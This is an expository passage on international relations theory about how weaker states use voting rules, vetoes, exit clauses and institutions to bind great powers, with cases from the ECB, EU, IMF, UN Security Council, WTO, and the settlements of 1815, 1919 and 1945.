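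Germany protected these principles better than it had at home. The German parliament could change the Bundesbank's mandate by ordinary law, while changing the European Central Bank's mandate requires the agreement of every member state. France had gained a say, but the most important question was already settled. Moravcsik's second step predicts this outcome because Germany, unlike France, could accept the existing system.

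Grieco's thesis survives the objection in a reduced form. He had claimed that weaker partners would seek a say, and that this might only lessen their domination by stronger ones. The governors still had to set interest rates and decide how to respond to a crisis, and French or Italian governors could now influence those decisions. He could not know whether they would. The 1996 article ends by leaving open whether institutions or the underlying differences in power would matter more to Europe's monetary future.

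### Whether the thesis rescues realism after the fact

Critics also objected that if a realist theory cannot predict whether power or institutions will prevail, it is unclear what would count against it. Moravcsik and Jeffrey Legro made this argument in 1999. Realists had long held that institutions reflect the distribution of power and do not alter it, but Grieco was now claiming that a weak state could use an institution to take power from a strong one. On his account, a state facing a powerful neighbour might balance against it, submit to it or make a contract with it, and realism would have predicted all three. Legro and Moravcsik thought he had adopted the institutionalists' central idea, that institutions make promises credible, while still calling his theory realist.

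Grieco had prepared a defence in 1995, based on the philosopher Imre Lakatos's view that scientists may add a hypothesis to a theory in trouble if the addition also predicts something new. Lakatos considered an addition that only explains away the failure a sign of decline. Grieco could fairly claim some new content, because his thesis predicts demands for voice wherever unequal partners negotiate rules. He also pointed out that realists had the idea before Maastricht. Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of the 1950s, had described the Coal and Steel Community as a French attempt to limit German power through a common institution.

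Other realists defended a looser definition of the school. In Feaver, Hellman and colleagues' *Brother, Can You Spare a Paradigm?*, an exchange of letters with the critics Legro and Moravcsik, Peter Feaver accused them of crafting "a curiously rigid doctrine" and then wondering why so few realists followed it. In Wagner's view, neorealists have moved closer to other scholars who assume that states act rationally by adding institutions and perceptions to their explanations.

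The charge is mostly right about the label, since Waltz's theory does not yield the thesis and an institutionalist could accept all of the thesis's premises. But the label matters little for the study of binding. The thesis makes a claim about weaker states that researchers can check against negotiating records, and whether the claim is true does not depend on which school of theory it belongs to.

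### Luxembourg and the Baltic states

France is a poor model for most countries that hope to bind a stronger one. Grieco limited his thesis to partners that are "still influential". France could have stopped the monetary union by refusing to join, but a small state like Luxembourg could not have.

Luxembourg nonetheless gained more formal voice than any other founder. It had tied its franc to Belgium's since the 1920s, and when Belgium devalued by 8.5 per cent in 1982 with hardly any consultation, Luxembourg's currency fell too. Luxembourg did not have a full central bank until 1998, when its governor received the same vote as the president of the Bundesbank. Its politicians had some influence of their own because they were useful go-betweens. Jean-Claude Juncker chaired the finance ministers' negotiations on the union in the first half of 1991, and from 2005 to 2013 he presided over the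 Eurogroup, the regular meeting of finance ministers from the euro countries. But Luxembourg did not have to win the rule of equal votes, because larger countries' central bankers had accepted it for their own reasons.

The Baltic states joined the monetary union after others had written its rules. Thorhallsson and Steinsson contrast Luxembourg, a rich founding member at the centre of European politics, with these young states on the Union's edge beside Russia. Estonia fixed its currency to the German mark in 1992 and later to the euro, with foreign reserves backing the money it issued, so it followed German and then European monetary policy for more than eighteen years without a vote on it. It adopted the euro in 2011, followed by Latvia in 2014 and Lithuania in 2015. Joining gave all three a say, but they also wanted cheaper credit and firmer ties to the West, and it is hard to tell how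 much the vote mattered to them.

A small state also needs people who can use its seat. An Estonian official told Schoeller that his country defined its national interest in "not more than half of the questions" and otherwise followed the general thinking. The larger of the small states, such as Finland and the Netherlands, had clear positions on most matters but needed allies.

A small state may do without a voice in monetary policy altogether, as Denmark does. It keeps its krone tied to the euro and normally follows the European Central Bank's interest rates, but it has no vote there because its citizens rejected the euro in a referendum in 2000. The Danes evidently did not object to this arrangement enough to give up their currency, and they can still abandon the peg. Grieco's thesis therefore describes Luxembourg's position adequately, but it explains little about how Luxembourg reached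 that position and almost nothing about states that join later.

### The euro crisis

From 2010, Greece, Ireland, Portugal and other members had trouble borrowing, and investors began to doubt that the euro would last. The crisis tested members' voice in the central bank and in the meetings of governments, with very different results.

The German representatives at the European Central Bank lost the dispute over buying the bonds of governments in difficulty. The Governing Council decided to start purchases in May 2010, over the objections of the Bundesbank's president, Axel Weber, who left office early the next year. Jürgen Stark, the German on the bank's board, announced his resignation in September 2011. A year later the council approved a plan for potentially unlimited purchases, and only Weber's successor, Jens Weidmann, voted against it. The plan calmed the markets before the bank had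 bought any bonds under it. The Bundesbank could have refused such a policy under the old monetary system, and according to Good Authority, by 2012 it probably regretted having accepted equal votes.

The German government had not lost, however. Angela Merkel's ministers accepted the plan, which spared them from asking parliament for larger rescue funds. The bank would buy only the bonds of countries that had agreed to a rescue programme with conditions, and no such programme could begin without German consent.

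When governments dealt with one another directly, the debtors fared badly. *Analyzing Inter-State Negotiations in the Eurozone Crisis and Beyond* (Frieden and Walter 2018) concludes that creditor countries shifted most of the costs of the crisis onto debtor countries. It draws on studies that recorded governments' positions on 47 reform proposals and compared them with the outcomes. One of these studies found, surprisingly, that Germany did not dictate the terms.

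Frieden and Walter explain the apparent contradiction by pointing to reforms that were never formally proposed, such as thorough debt restructuring. If a powerful state keeps four of ten possible reforms off the agenda, it can lose on half of the remaining six and still get its way on seven of the ten. Counting wins and losses on formal proposals misses most of that power.

Degner and Leuffen examined almost all the contested proposals from 2010 to 2015 and found that France and Germany together removed issues from the agenda, so other members could take positions only on what was left. France therefore gained something like the influence that Grieco said it wanted, but much of that influence came from private agreement with Germany, which excluded the smaller members.

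Ireland's experience shows that a seat in the central bank could do little for a small government. In November 2010 the bank's president, Jean-Claude Trichet, wrote to the Irish finance minister that the bank would permit further emergency lending to Irish banks only if Ireland requested a rescue. A day earlier Patrick Honohan, Ireland's central bank governor and a member of the Governing Council, had said on Irish radio that he expected the country to take a large loan, which the government had not yet admitted. Honohan was independent of his government, as Article 7 requires.

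Greece had a vote in the European Central Bank and a minister, Yanis Varoufakis, in the Eurogroup. In June 2015 the Eurogroup issued a statement on Greece without his consent. By his account, officials told him that the group was informal and that no written rule bound its president. Greek voters rejected the creditors' terms on 5 July. Eight days later the prime minister accepted terms at least as harsh, while the country's banks were closed and the European Central Bank was refusing to increase its emergency lending.

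Greece's position was weak because it badly wanted to keep the euro. The studies that Frieden and Walter review found that EU members outside the euro had more bargaining power over its reform than members inside, whose deep commitment to the currency partly offset their influence. Grieco treated membership as a way for weaker states to gain a say, but it can also make them too dependent on the arrangement to risk using that say.

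Some small states did change an outcome. After 2017 Germany moved towards a French plan for a separate eurozone budget, and eight northern countries, including the three Baltic states, publicly opposed the plan. Drawing on 26 interview sessions with officials, Schoeller reports that governments first reduced it to a fund for encouraging national reforms and then dropped it. The eight countries were defending rules that Germany had written and had not fully abandoned, whereas Greece and Ireland had needed to change those rules.

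## Votes, vetoes and exit clauses inside organizations

Equal votes on decisions that bind every member, like those at the European Central Bank, are rare. When each state has one vote, governments have usually avoided putting the most important decisions to a vote. The strongest members have usually obtained extra votes or a veto in organizations that can lend billions or authorize a war.

Small states can outvote great powers in the United Nations General Assembly. Important resolutions need two thirds of the votes, or 129 if all 193 members take part, and the 129 least populous members have about a tenth of the world's people. But outside the UN's budget and internal business, the Assembly can only make recommendations, so a great power can lose a vote there without being bound by the result.

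### Luxembourg's vote in 1958

The six founders of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, gave their ministers weighted votes. Germany, France and Italy had four each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass. Luxembourg seemed overrepresented, because it had a quarter of Germany's votes but only about 300,000 people, compared with Germany's roughly 54 million.

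Luxembourg's single vote could never change a result. A proposal needed 12 votes to pass, so Luxembourg's vote would matter only if the other five members cast exactly 11 in favour. They could not, because each held two or four votes and their total was always even.

The Penrose-Banzhaf index, a common measure of voting power, counts how often a member's vote would decide the outcome if every combination of the other votes were equally likely. In a six-member body, the other five members can vote yes or no in 32 combinations. Germany's vote was decisive in 10 of them, Belgium's in six and Luxembourg's in none.

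*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) shows that this textbook case describes only one of the Community's voting rules, the one for proposals from the European Commission, its executive body. On other weighted votes, four of the six states also had to agree. Germany, France and Italy had enough votes between them but needed a fourth country, which could be Luxembourg. Even on Commission proposals, the ministers could amend the text only unanimously, so Luxembourg could block any amendment.

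Luxembourg also had close partners in Belgium and the Netherlands. The three could have agreed always to cast their five votes together, following the majority among them. If Germany and France then favoured a proposal, Italy opposed it, and Belgium and the Netherlands disagreed, Luxembourg would decide whether the proposal received 13 votes or eight. Its vote would be decisive in six of the 32 combinations of the other five members' votes, as often as Belgium's. The three countries had an economic union and often took common positions, but that does not prove that they voted as a bloc.

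The formal rules soon mattered less. According to the CVCE, a research centre on European integration, the treaty provided for more majority voting by the end of 1965. France objected and boycotted the ministers' meetings. Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, chaired the talks that ended the boycott in 1966. In practice, ministers would now keep negotiating when a member's vital interests were at stake, which gave every member an informal veto. Luxembourg gained this power, which its vote had never given it, because France, a much larger country, had refused to be outvoted.

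Luxembourg's formal voting power increased in 1973, when Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined the European Communities. It now had two of the 58 votes in the Council, a smaller share than before, but a proposal needed 41 votes to pass. The four largest members together had 40, so Luxembourg could supply the missing vote.

### The European Union's double majority

According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, the EU's ministers now adopt about 80 per cent of its laws under a rule that requires votes in favour from at least 15 of the 27 members, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. If fewer than four states vote against a proposal, it passes however large their populations are.

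That last condition protects small members from the largest ones. Germany, France and Italy have 46.84 per cent of the EU's population, according to the official 2026 figures in *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025). A law passes if only those three oppose it, but fails if Luxembourg, with 0.15 per cent, joins them. The 13 least populous members, with less than 10 per cent of the population, can also block a law together because only 14 states would be left to support it.

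Small states seldom have a reason to vote as a bloc. Thorhallsson and Steinsson point out that small states' interests vary too much for them to form natural coalitions, except on questions about size itself, such as voting rules.

Schneider (2011), in *Weak States and Institutionalized Bargaining Power in International Organizations*, argues that in routine EU bargaining the division of benefits depends more on members' political and economic leverage than on formal allocation rules. Weak states therefore do badly in routine bargaining.

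Most EU foreign policy decisions still require unanimity, which gives Malta the same veto as Germany. Eleven members want to limit such vetoes, according to bne IntelliNews' *11 EU members push to curb foreign policy vetoes* (September 2026). A small state can use this veto to restrain a larger member only when that member acts through the EU. Malta can stop the EU from adopting a common policy towards Libya, but it cannot stop France from pursuing its own.

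### The IMF's 85 per cent rule

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that cannot pay their foreign bills, weights votes mainly by members' financial contributions, or quotas. Each member gets the same number of basic votes, plus one vote for every 100,000 units of its quota. Ethiopia has 4,459 votes, of which roughly 1,450 are basic votes. *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* (Yaregal, 2026) puts Ethiopia's share at 0.09 per cent of the total, while the United States has 16.49 per cent. Ethiopia shares a seat on the executive board with 16 other African countries, and together they have 1.40 per cent of the votes.

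The board can take most everyday decisions by a simple majority, but the biggest, such as changing quotas or the Fund's charter, need 85 per cent of the vote. Any member with more than 15 per cent can therefore block them, and only the United States has that much. It has let its share fall over the years to make room for others but has been careful to protect its veto, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026). In 1978 members raised the majority for amending the charter from 80 to 85 per cent, which allowed the United States to keep its veto even if its share fell below 20 per cent.

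In December 2023 the IMF's governors approved a 50 per cent increase in every member's quota, to take effect once members with 85 per cent of all quotas had consented. By late October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 per cent had done so, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The United States, with about 17.4 per cent of quotas, was not among them. It could veto the increase because all the other members together held only about 82.6 per cent.

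A great power can hold up a decision simply because its legislature has other priorities. *IMF's Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure 'scary' lending firepower* (Reuters, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the IMF's managing director was still hoping the US Congress would approve the quota increase. The next month the board moved the deadline again, to 15 November. Every member's quota was to rise by the same percentage, which would hardly have changed anyone's share of the votes, so the delay did not protect American influence.

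The standard measure of voting power gives a strange result for this rule. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites research by Dennis Leech in which American power in the IMF was much greater than the American share of votes, but fell steeply as the required majority rose. A simplified example helps explain why. Suppose one member has 16 votes, 84 others have one each, and each member is equally likely to vote yes or no. When 51 votes are needed, the small members usually split fairly evenly, and the large member decides the result about nine times in ten. When 85 are needed, it almost never does, because too few small members vote yes for the proposal to pass even with its support.

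Real votes are not random, because members usually bring a quota increase to a vote only after most of them support it. The outcome then depends on the United States, which has 16 votes. The high threshold also limits the United States, which cannot push through a major change without the support of nearly all the other members. A great power that likes the existing rules will accept this limit in return for being able to block changes.

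### The Security Council veto

The Security Council has 15 members, and a resolution needs nine votes. Each permanent member can veto anything except procedural decisions, but abstaining does not block a resolution. Seven of the ten elected members can also block a resolution by withholding their votes, because that leaves at most eight in favor. But the elected members cannot pass a substantive resolution that a permanent member votes against, even if all ten support it.

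If all combinations of votes are counted equally and abstentions are treated as votes against, a permanent member of the UN Security Council has the decisive vote about ten times as often as an elected member. This ratio understates the difference, because the veto matters most when a permanent member is itself accused of breaking the rules and can stop the Council from acting against it. The UN Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force, and members have often ignored the requirement.

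Small states objected to the veto at the San Francisco conference of 1945. Tom Connally, a senator on the US delegation, tore up a copy of the draft Charter in front of them to show what they would be doing if they rejected the veto. They gave way, and they cannot remove the veto now, because any amendment to the Charter needs the consent of all five permanent members. In 2022 the General Assembly adopted a proposal led by Liechtenstein, which has about 40,000 people, to meet within ten working days of every veto. The country that cast the veto now faces a public debate, though the debate does not overturn it.

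### How consensus works in trade negotiations

On paper, consensus treats small states better than any of these rules, because any member present can block a decision by formally objecting. The World Trade Organization works this way, as did its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). But the political scientist Richard Steinberg, a former lawyer for the US trade negotiators, argued in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) that great powers usually got what they wanted from trade talks under both.

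In Steinberg's account, the United States and the European Community first agreed on a proposal, then took it to Japan and Canada, and then to a meeting of perhaps 20 or 30 governments. By the time the whole membership saw a text, changing it would have upset a bargain among the largest traders. A small state could still object, but it needed their markets far more than they needed its market. It also needed someone in the room who understood the text, and a very small state could have few qualified people. In an extreme example cited by Thorhallsson and Steinsson, only two Tuvaluans working in newly independent Tuvalu had university degrees.

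Steinberg's best evidence is the end of the Uruguay Round, the 1986–1994 negotiations that created the World Trade Organization. Many developing countries disliked the proposed rules on patents and services and could have refused to sign them. The United States and the European Community therefore planned to leave the old GATT and join a new organization, whose members had to accept nearly all the agreements as a package. A country that refused would have lost its guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets. This made refusing too damaging, although no vote took place and nobody broke the consensus rule.

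The great powers still had good reasons to keep the consensus rule. They would have lost many votes under one state, one vote, and weaker members would not have accepted weighted votes. The great powers also learned from objections what the other states would accept, and consensus made the result look fair to legislatures and voters.

Steinberg found that weaker countries had more influence when governments launched a trade round and agreed on its subjects, and much less when they concluded it. His evidence comes largely from negotiating history and interviews, and the Uruguay Round was only one case. The tactic has been hard to repeat. The next round began at Doha in 2001, and members never agreed on the full package. Consensus protects weak states when strong states have no good alternative to the organization, but it gives them little protection when strong states can credibly threaten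 to take their markets elsewhere.

### Stone's model of informal control

A great power may accept fewer votes than its strength would suggest if it can still get its way when it really needs to. The political scientist Randall Stone developed this idea in *Controlling Institutions* (2011). In ordinary times, members follow the written rules, and weaker ones benefit from predictable decisions. When a crisis touches the strongest member's vital interests, that member takes control of the decision through informal influence, such as early access to the staff or pressure on other governments.

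Each time a strong state overrides an organization's rules, other members trust the organization less, and if it happens too often they may stop taking part. Suppose the strong state loses 5 units of benefit from this loss of trust. In nine cases out of ten it would gain only 2 by overriding the rules, so it follows them. In the tenth it would gain 12, so it takes control. The weaker members accept this because they do better in the other nine cases than they would with no organization. Both sides therefore have a reason to accept an arrangement that gives the strong state modest formal votes and informal control.

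The IMF's loan to Mexico in 1995 fits the model. Mexico was running out of dollars, and the United States, its neighbour and largest trading partner, wanted a rescue quickly. The Fund approved almost $18 billion, its largest loan up to then. Several European directors abstained in protest at how little time they had to discuss it. During South Korea's crisis in 1997, a senior US Treasury official, David Lipton, stayed in the same Seoul hotel as the IMF's negotiators while they worked out the terms.

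Stone also tested the argument statistically in a 2008 article on the conditions attached to IMF loans between 1992 and 2002. Countries that mattered to the United States faced a narrower range of conditions, but only when they were vulnerable enough to call on American help. In ordinary cases, the Fund's staff had wide discretion. The Congressional Research Service cites several studies in which American allies tended to get better terms from international lenders.

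Informal influence is difficult to prove because it leaves few records. IMF staff might treat an important American ally gently on their own judgement, knowing that its collapse would hurt many other countries. That explanation fits less well with Stone's finding that the advantage appears mainly in crises, though the finding does not rule it out. If Stone is right, counting votes will make a great power look more tightly bound than it is, because an organization can follow its rules for years until the great power cares enough about a case to override them.

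### Exit clauses as insurance

A weak state that expects to be outvoted in an organization can ask for the right to leave. In *Insuring the Weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans (2024) argue that weak states accept organizations dominated by strong ones if the founding treaty gives the weak states either a veto or a right to leave. In an earlier working paper, they model this reasoning as a game between a powerful core of members and a weak group.

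Suppose membership is initially worth 10 to the weak group, and leaving without a legal right to do so would reduce its payoff by 4 through lost reputation and disruption. The core can later change the policies at the weak group's expense. With no veto and no exit clause, the core can impose harm of up to 14, because at that point the weak group ends at −4 whether it stays or leaves. If an exit clause lets the weak group leave without penalty, the core can impose at most 10, which leaves the weak group no worse off than if it had never joined. With a veto, the weak group can block the changes and keep all 10.

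A veto is much better for the weak group, while the core would rather offer an exit clause. But if leaving brings an advantage of its own, as when one country quits an arms agreement while the others still observe it, the core may refuse an exit clause because members would use it.

*How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* quotes an adviser to the State Department who explained the IMF's exit clause in 1944. The adviser said that small nations could withdraw if the others neglected their interests, and that the larger nations' awareness of this "acts as a brake" on how they use their votes.

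The working paper combined two existing datasets, one on voting rules and one on exit clauses, to see whether the pattern held generally across 264 organizations founded between 1944 and 2014.

| Voting rule | Organizations | With an exit clause | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 94 | 39 | 41% |
| Majority, one state one vote | 122 | 70 | 57% |
| Weighted votes | 48 | 37 | 77% |

Exit clauses are more common in organizations where a small state can be outvoted. Daßler and colleagues used logistic regression to compare organizations, controlling for their size, subject and enforcement powers, and for differences in the founders' power and UN voting. The estimated chance of an exit clause was almost 70 per cent without a unanimity rule and about 40 per cent with one. Exit clauses were also more common where the founders' power was more unequal. The published article, which covers organizations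 created between 1945 and 2005, likewise concludes that vetoes and exit clauses act as substitutes.

These figures fit the insurance argument, but they do not show who asked for the clauses. A strong founder might want such a clause too, especially in an organization where many small members could outvote it. The full comparison uses only 171 of the 264 organizations because data were missing for the rest. Daßler and colleagues say they are looking for a combination of rules rather than proving that one causes the other.

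### When the strong member can leave too

An exit clause protects a small state from being worse off than outsiders, but it gives that state little bargaining power unless its departure would matter to the other members, as Iceland's would in NATO. If Ethiopia left the IMF, the Fund would lose 0.06 per cent of its resources, while Ethiopia would lose its place in a lending programme of about $3.4 billion. A clause written to reassure weak states can also give strong ones another means of pressure. A threat by the United States to use the same clause would be far more serious than Ethiopia's because it supplies more than a sixth of the Fund's quotas.

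The EU's exit clause, Article 50, has a similar history. According to the working paper, the eastern European countries about to join wanted it as protection against later policy changes. Only Britain, then one of the largest members, has used it. Great powers can also obtain an exit right that others lack. The World Health Organization's constitution has no withdrawal clause, but when the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved a right to leave on one year's notice.

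Exits are nonetheless uncommon. On the Cambridge Blog, Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas describe a dataset of nearly 500 withdrawals from 534 organizations since 1914. They find that withdrawals have not become more frequent over time, and that states often use them to negotiate for changes. But they list a state's power among the main factors behind leaving, along with dissatisfaction and disagreement with other members.

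Daßler and colleagues think that as a founding power declines and loses votes and allies inside an organization, it becomes more likely to use vetoes and exit threats to extract concessions. They suggest either giving such powers special privileges to keep them in or penalizing powerful members that leave. Privileges would restore some of the inequality that small states hoped to reduce. Penalties would protect small states better, but a great power would have to accept them before joining, and could refuse to join instead.

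## Why a great power would accept limits on its own power

Small states may ask for votes, vetoes or penalties for leaving, but a great power has to agree to them. In *After Victory*, the political scientist John Ikenberry (2000) offers the best-known explanation of why it might. He argues that a state at the height of its power can gain by limiting how it uses that power, if weaker states then accept an order it favours. He calls this strategic restraint.

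### The bargain after a great war

Ikenberry studied the settlements that followed major wars, because such wars destroy the old rules and can leave one state far stronger than the others. That state has three broad choices. It can dominate, using its strength to win each dispute over who gets what. It can withdraw and abandon the others, or it can build institutions that other states will accept and that will outlast its advantage.

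The argument for institutions begins with weaker states' fears that the victor will dominate them or leave them to face their enemies alone. France had reason for both fears in 1919, because it owed the United States billions of dollars and wanted American soldiers to return if Germany attacked again.

These fears may lead other states to arm or look for other allies, and the victor must then spend more on threats and rewards to get its way. It would spend less if the others followed the rules because they found them tolerable. Ikenberry also assumes that the victor's lead will shrink as other countries recover. Rules agreed while it is strongest can still benefit it after it can no longer impose the same terms. He calls this lock-in, because the rules hold other states to arrangements that suit the victor.

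The victor could break a mere promise of restraint whenever it liked, but Ikenberry thinks institutions make the promise believable because they are hard to undo. Once ministries, armies and companies have organized their work around an institution, leaving it disrupts all of them, and the disruption is greater the longer the institution has been in place. American forces in Europe, for example, came to rely on their allies' ports, railways and airfields.

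Ikenberry compares the result to a national constitution, which keeps the winner of one election from using its victory to win all later ones. The losers can accept defeat because it is limited and temporary. Such an order, he writes, will "limit the returns to power". He treats this as an ideal that no postwar settlement has fully reached.

### An illustrative calculation

Invented numbers make the trade-off easier to see. Suppose a strong state can bargain freely with weaker ones or accept binding rules, with these benefits to itself:

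| Arrangement | Now | Each later period |
|---|---|---|
| Free bargaining, if the strong state declines | 80 | 50 |
| Free bargaining, if it does not decline | 80 | 80 |
| Binding rules | 65 | 65 |

A great power's choice depends on its discount factor, *d*, which measures how much it values the future. If *d* is 0.9, a benefit of 10 in the next period is worth 9 to it today.

A state that expects to decline might gain 80 from free bargaining now but only 50 in each later period, while rules would give it 65 in every period. If it values each period at *d* times the one before, free bargaining is worth 80 + 50*d*/(1−*d*) in total and the rules are worth 65/(1−*d*). The rules are worth more if *d* is greater than 0.5. At 0.9, they are worth 650 and free bargaining is worth 530. A government that cares little about what happens after the next election might have a *d* of 0.3, and it would prefer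 free bargaining, worth about 101, to the rules, worth about 93.

If the strong state expects no decline, it loses 15 in every period by following the rules, or 15/(1−*d*) in total. It will stay only if it would lose at least that much by leaving. At a *d* of 0.9 this is 150, ten times what it gains from one period of ignoring the rules. Lost bases, lost markets and other states' distrust might add up to that much, but this isn't guaranteed.

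Ikenberry's argument is much stronger for a state that expects to decline. Expecting decline was reasonable for the United States in 1945. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that the American share of world manufacturing fell from about 45 per cent in 1953 to 32 per cent in 1980. It was less reasonable after the Cold War, when, as Ikenberry noted, the United States led its nearest rival by more than any leading state had in three centuries.

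The weaker states also have to agree. Suppose the two sides divide 100 in each period. Free bargaining gives the weaker states 20 now and 50 in every later period, while the rules give them 35 throughout. If both sides have the same discount factor, the weaker states prefer the rules only when it is below 0.5, but at those values the strong state prefers free bargaining. Ikenberry recognizes this puzzle, since weaker states that expect the leader to decline might gain by waiting for a better deal.

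A deal can work if the weaker states are in more of a hurry than the strong one. European governments in 1947 needed food and fuel that winter and could not wait twenty years for American power to fade. A deal can also work if cooperation creates a surplus, perhaps through trade and a lower risk of war. If the rules raised the total to 115, the weaker states could have 50 from the start while the strong state kept its 65.

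### The power gap and democracy

Ikenberry expects this kind of bargain to be more likely when the gap in power is large and the governments are democratic. A large gap gives the leading state more to offer and the others more reason to want protection against it.

But a large gap also increases the temptation to do without rules. If the strong state in the example could get 95 now instead of 80, and the rules still gave it 65, it would accept them only if its discount factor exceeded two thirds. If the rules gave it 75, a discount factor of about 0.44 would be enough. A larger gap therefore helps only if the weaker states settle for less, which is not what they hope to get from binding a great power.

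Democracy is supposed to help because outsiders can see how a democratic government reaches its decisions and can try to influence them. Ikenberry, like Grieco, writes of "voice opportunities", which here come partly from the leading state's own political system. A Danish diplomat could follow a dispute over American policy in the newspapers, visit the senators involved and object before the president decided. Ikenberry also thinks institutions linking democracies are harder to undo than those linking other kinds of state.

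Elections can make a great power's promise to limit its power less reliable, because voters may replace the leaders who made it with others who opposed it. A dictator may be less open, but can stay in office for decades.

### The settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945

After Napoleon's defeat, Britain, the leading power, returned Java and other captured colonies to the Dutch. In November 1815 it agreed with Austria, Prussia and Russia to hold regular meetings. The four admitted France in 1818 because they preferred to keep a dangerous state close. But a proposal for a general guarantee of security failed. Ikenberry blames the lack of democracy, which left governments unable to make binding commitments, and also points to Tsar Alexander I's highly personal foreign policy. The tsar had persuaded the rulers of Austria and Prussia to sign a pledge to govern by Christian principles, which the British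 foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, called "sublime mysticism and nonsense".

The settlement still lasted. No two European great powers fought each other until 1854, although Britain pulled back from the meetings in the early 1820s. A long peace among unequal states evidently did not require democracies or strong institutions.

In 1919 the leading Western powers were democracies, and Woodrow Wilson proposed a much more ambitious institution, the League of Nations. Ikenberry believes an agreement was within reach, but the US Senate rejected the peace treaty. In the last vote, in March 1920, supporters fell seven votes short of the required two thirds. Wilson had urged Democrats to oppose that version because it contained Republican reservations. France also lost the separate promise of American help that Wilson had signed, and the British promise that depended on it.

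Ikenberry attributes the failure mainly to Wilson's stubbornness, poor use of American power and missed opportunities, rather than to the conditions in his theory. But he has only three main cases, so treating one of them as bad luck weakens his argument. An elected legislature is supposed to help make a democracy's promises believable, but in this case it blocked the promise.

Both conditions were strongest in 1945. Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the creation of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the United Nations, NATO and a security treaty with Japan. It showed real restraint in some respects, letting European governments discriminate against American goods for most of the 1950s and asking them to propose jointly how to divide the first year of Marshall aid.

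However, Ikenberry writes that the United States also tried to lock other states in while keeping itself "as unencumbered as possible". Under NATO's founding treaty, for example, if one member is attacked, each of the others must take "such action as it deems necessary", which let the United States decide for itself whether to go to war.

The Soviet threat makes the 1945 case as hard to interpret as NATO's history. Ikenberry accepts this and relies on what happened once the threat had gone. In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, Ikenberry (1998) had already argued that American restraint and binding institutions explained why the alliances did not weaken as many realists expected. In the book he goes further and suggests that Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany in NATO partly because Western institutions made it less likely that the West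 would exploit Soviet weakness. Soviet leaders also badly needed money, and West Germany promised 12 billion marks, mostly to bring home and house the Soviet troops in eastern Germany.

### West Germany's commitment in the 1950s

West Germany accepted limits when it was weak and its neighbours expected it to become strong again. *European Integration as a Solution to War* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier, 2005) treats the choice as a way to avoid a preventive war. A country that expects a neighbour to overtake it has a reason to attack, or to cripple the neighbour's economy, while it still can. The neighbour may promise to behave well later, but once strong it will have little reason to keep its word.

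France first tried to keep Germany weak. Under a French plan of 1946, the Allies were to limit German steel output and send France an extra 20 million tons of German coal a year. In 1947 the United States demanded more German steel for Europe's defence and made Marshall aid to France conditional on French consent. In May 1950, only after the policy of keeping Germany weak had failed, the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed what became the European Coal and Steel Community. The German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, welcomed the proposal because it would end Allied limits on German industry and let him show the French that Germany wanted peace.

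Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier use a formal model to work out what such an institution must do. To take an invented example, suppose France and its partners have a 70 per cent chance of winning a war now but only a 40 per cent chance after Germany recovers. They will want about 70 of every 100 units at stake in return for not fighting now. A recovered Germany will demand about 60. The two claims come to 130, which is 30 too many, and the excess equals the shift in power. (Counting the cost of war changes each claim but not their total.)

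To close this gap, the institution must either give Germany 30 units of extra benefit that disappear if it leaves, or impose a loss of 30 units on Germany for leaving. It must also hold each side's bargaining power at the original level. Otherwise Germany could use its new strength to rewrite the terms while remaining a member.

The proposed European Defence Community would have been very hard to leave. It would have combined soldiers from different countries in one army with one budget, so Germany could not have fought alone without rebuilding its forces. The French parliament rejected the plan in 1954, and many opponents thought it gave France too little protection. Germany joined NATO instead, with a ceiling on its troops.

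The European Economic Community relied more on benefits. Trade among its six members grew by half between 1958 and 1960. But about 70 per cent of German exports went to countries outside the Community, and the economics minister, Ludwig Erhard, preferred a British plan for a wider free-trade area. Adenauer overruled him for the sake of relations with France. His decision is good evidence that he put politics ahead of exports, but not that the Community bound Germany. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier doubt that the other members would have closed their markets if Germany had left. They also consider the Community's budget too small to bind Germany tightly, although leaving would have put payments to farmers and poorer regions at risk.

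The Community also gave its largest members equal votes. In the early 2000s Germany had 22 per cent of the European Union's people but 11 per cent of the votes in the Council. The double majority replaced that arrangement in 2014. War between France and Germany was unthinkable by then, so the change shows little about whether equal votes had mattered in the 1950s.

The study adds that timing matters. Ikenberry's leading state makes its bargain at its peak because it expects to decline, while West Germany made one near its lowest point because it expected to rise and needed its neighbours' consent. Both made their bargains before power shifted. Those who hope to bind a future great power should therefore start while it still needs their consent, because they lose leverage as it grows stronger.

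Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier also explain why governments did not try binding earlier. In their model, binding is less likely if the expected shift in power is large, leaders expect war to do little damage, governments value their independence highly, or the institution offers little gain. Before 1914, many leaders expected a short war, and nationalism made shared authority hard to accept. The model fits the years after 1918 less well. France had just fought a terrible war and knew that Germany would recover, and French officials had drawn up plans for economic integration before the fighting ended. Britain and the United States dismissed the plans, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier leave open why France didn't go further on its own.

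### Schweller's objection

In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, a review of Ikenberry's book, the realist Randall Schweller (2001) called the book a "hugely successful first step" but doubted its main theoretical innovation, the idea that binding institutions can limit a dominant state. He argued that institutions "cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding strong states", a line Henry Nau quotes in *Institutionalized Disagreement* (Jervis, Nau and Schweller, 2002), an exchange of letters about the review.

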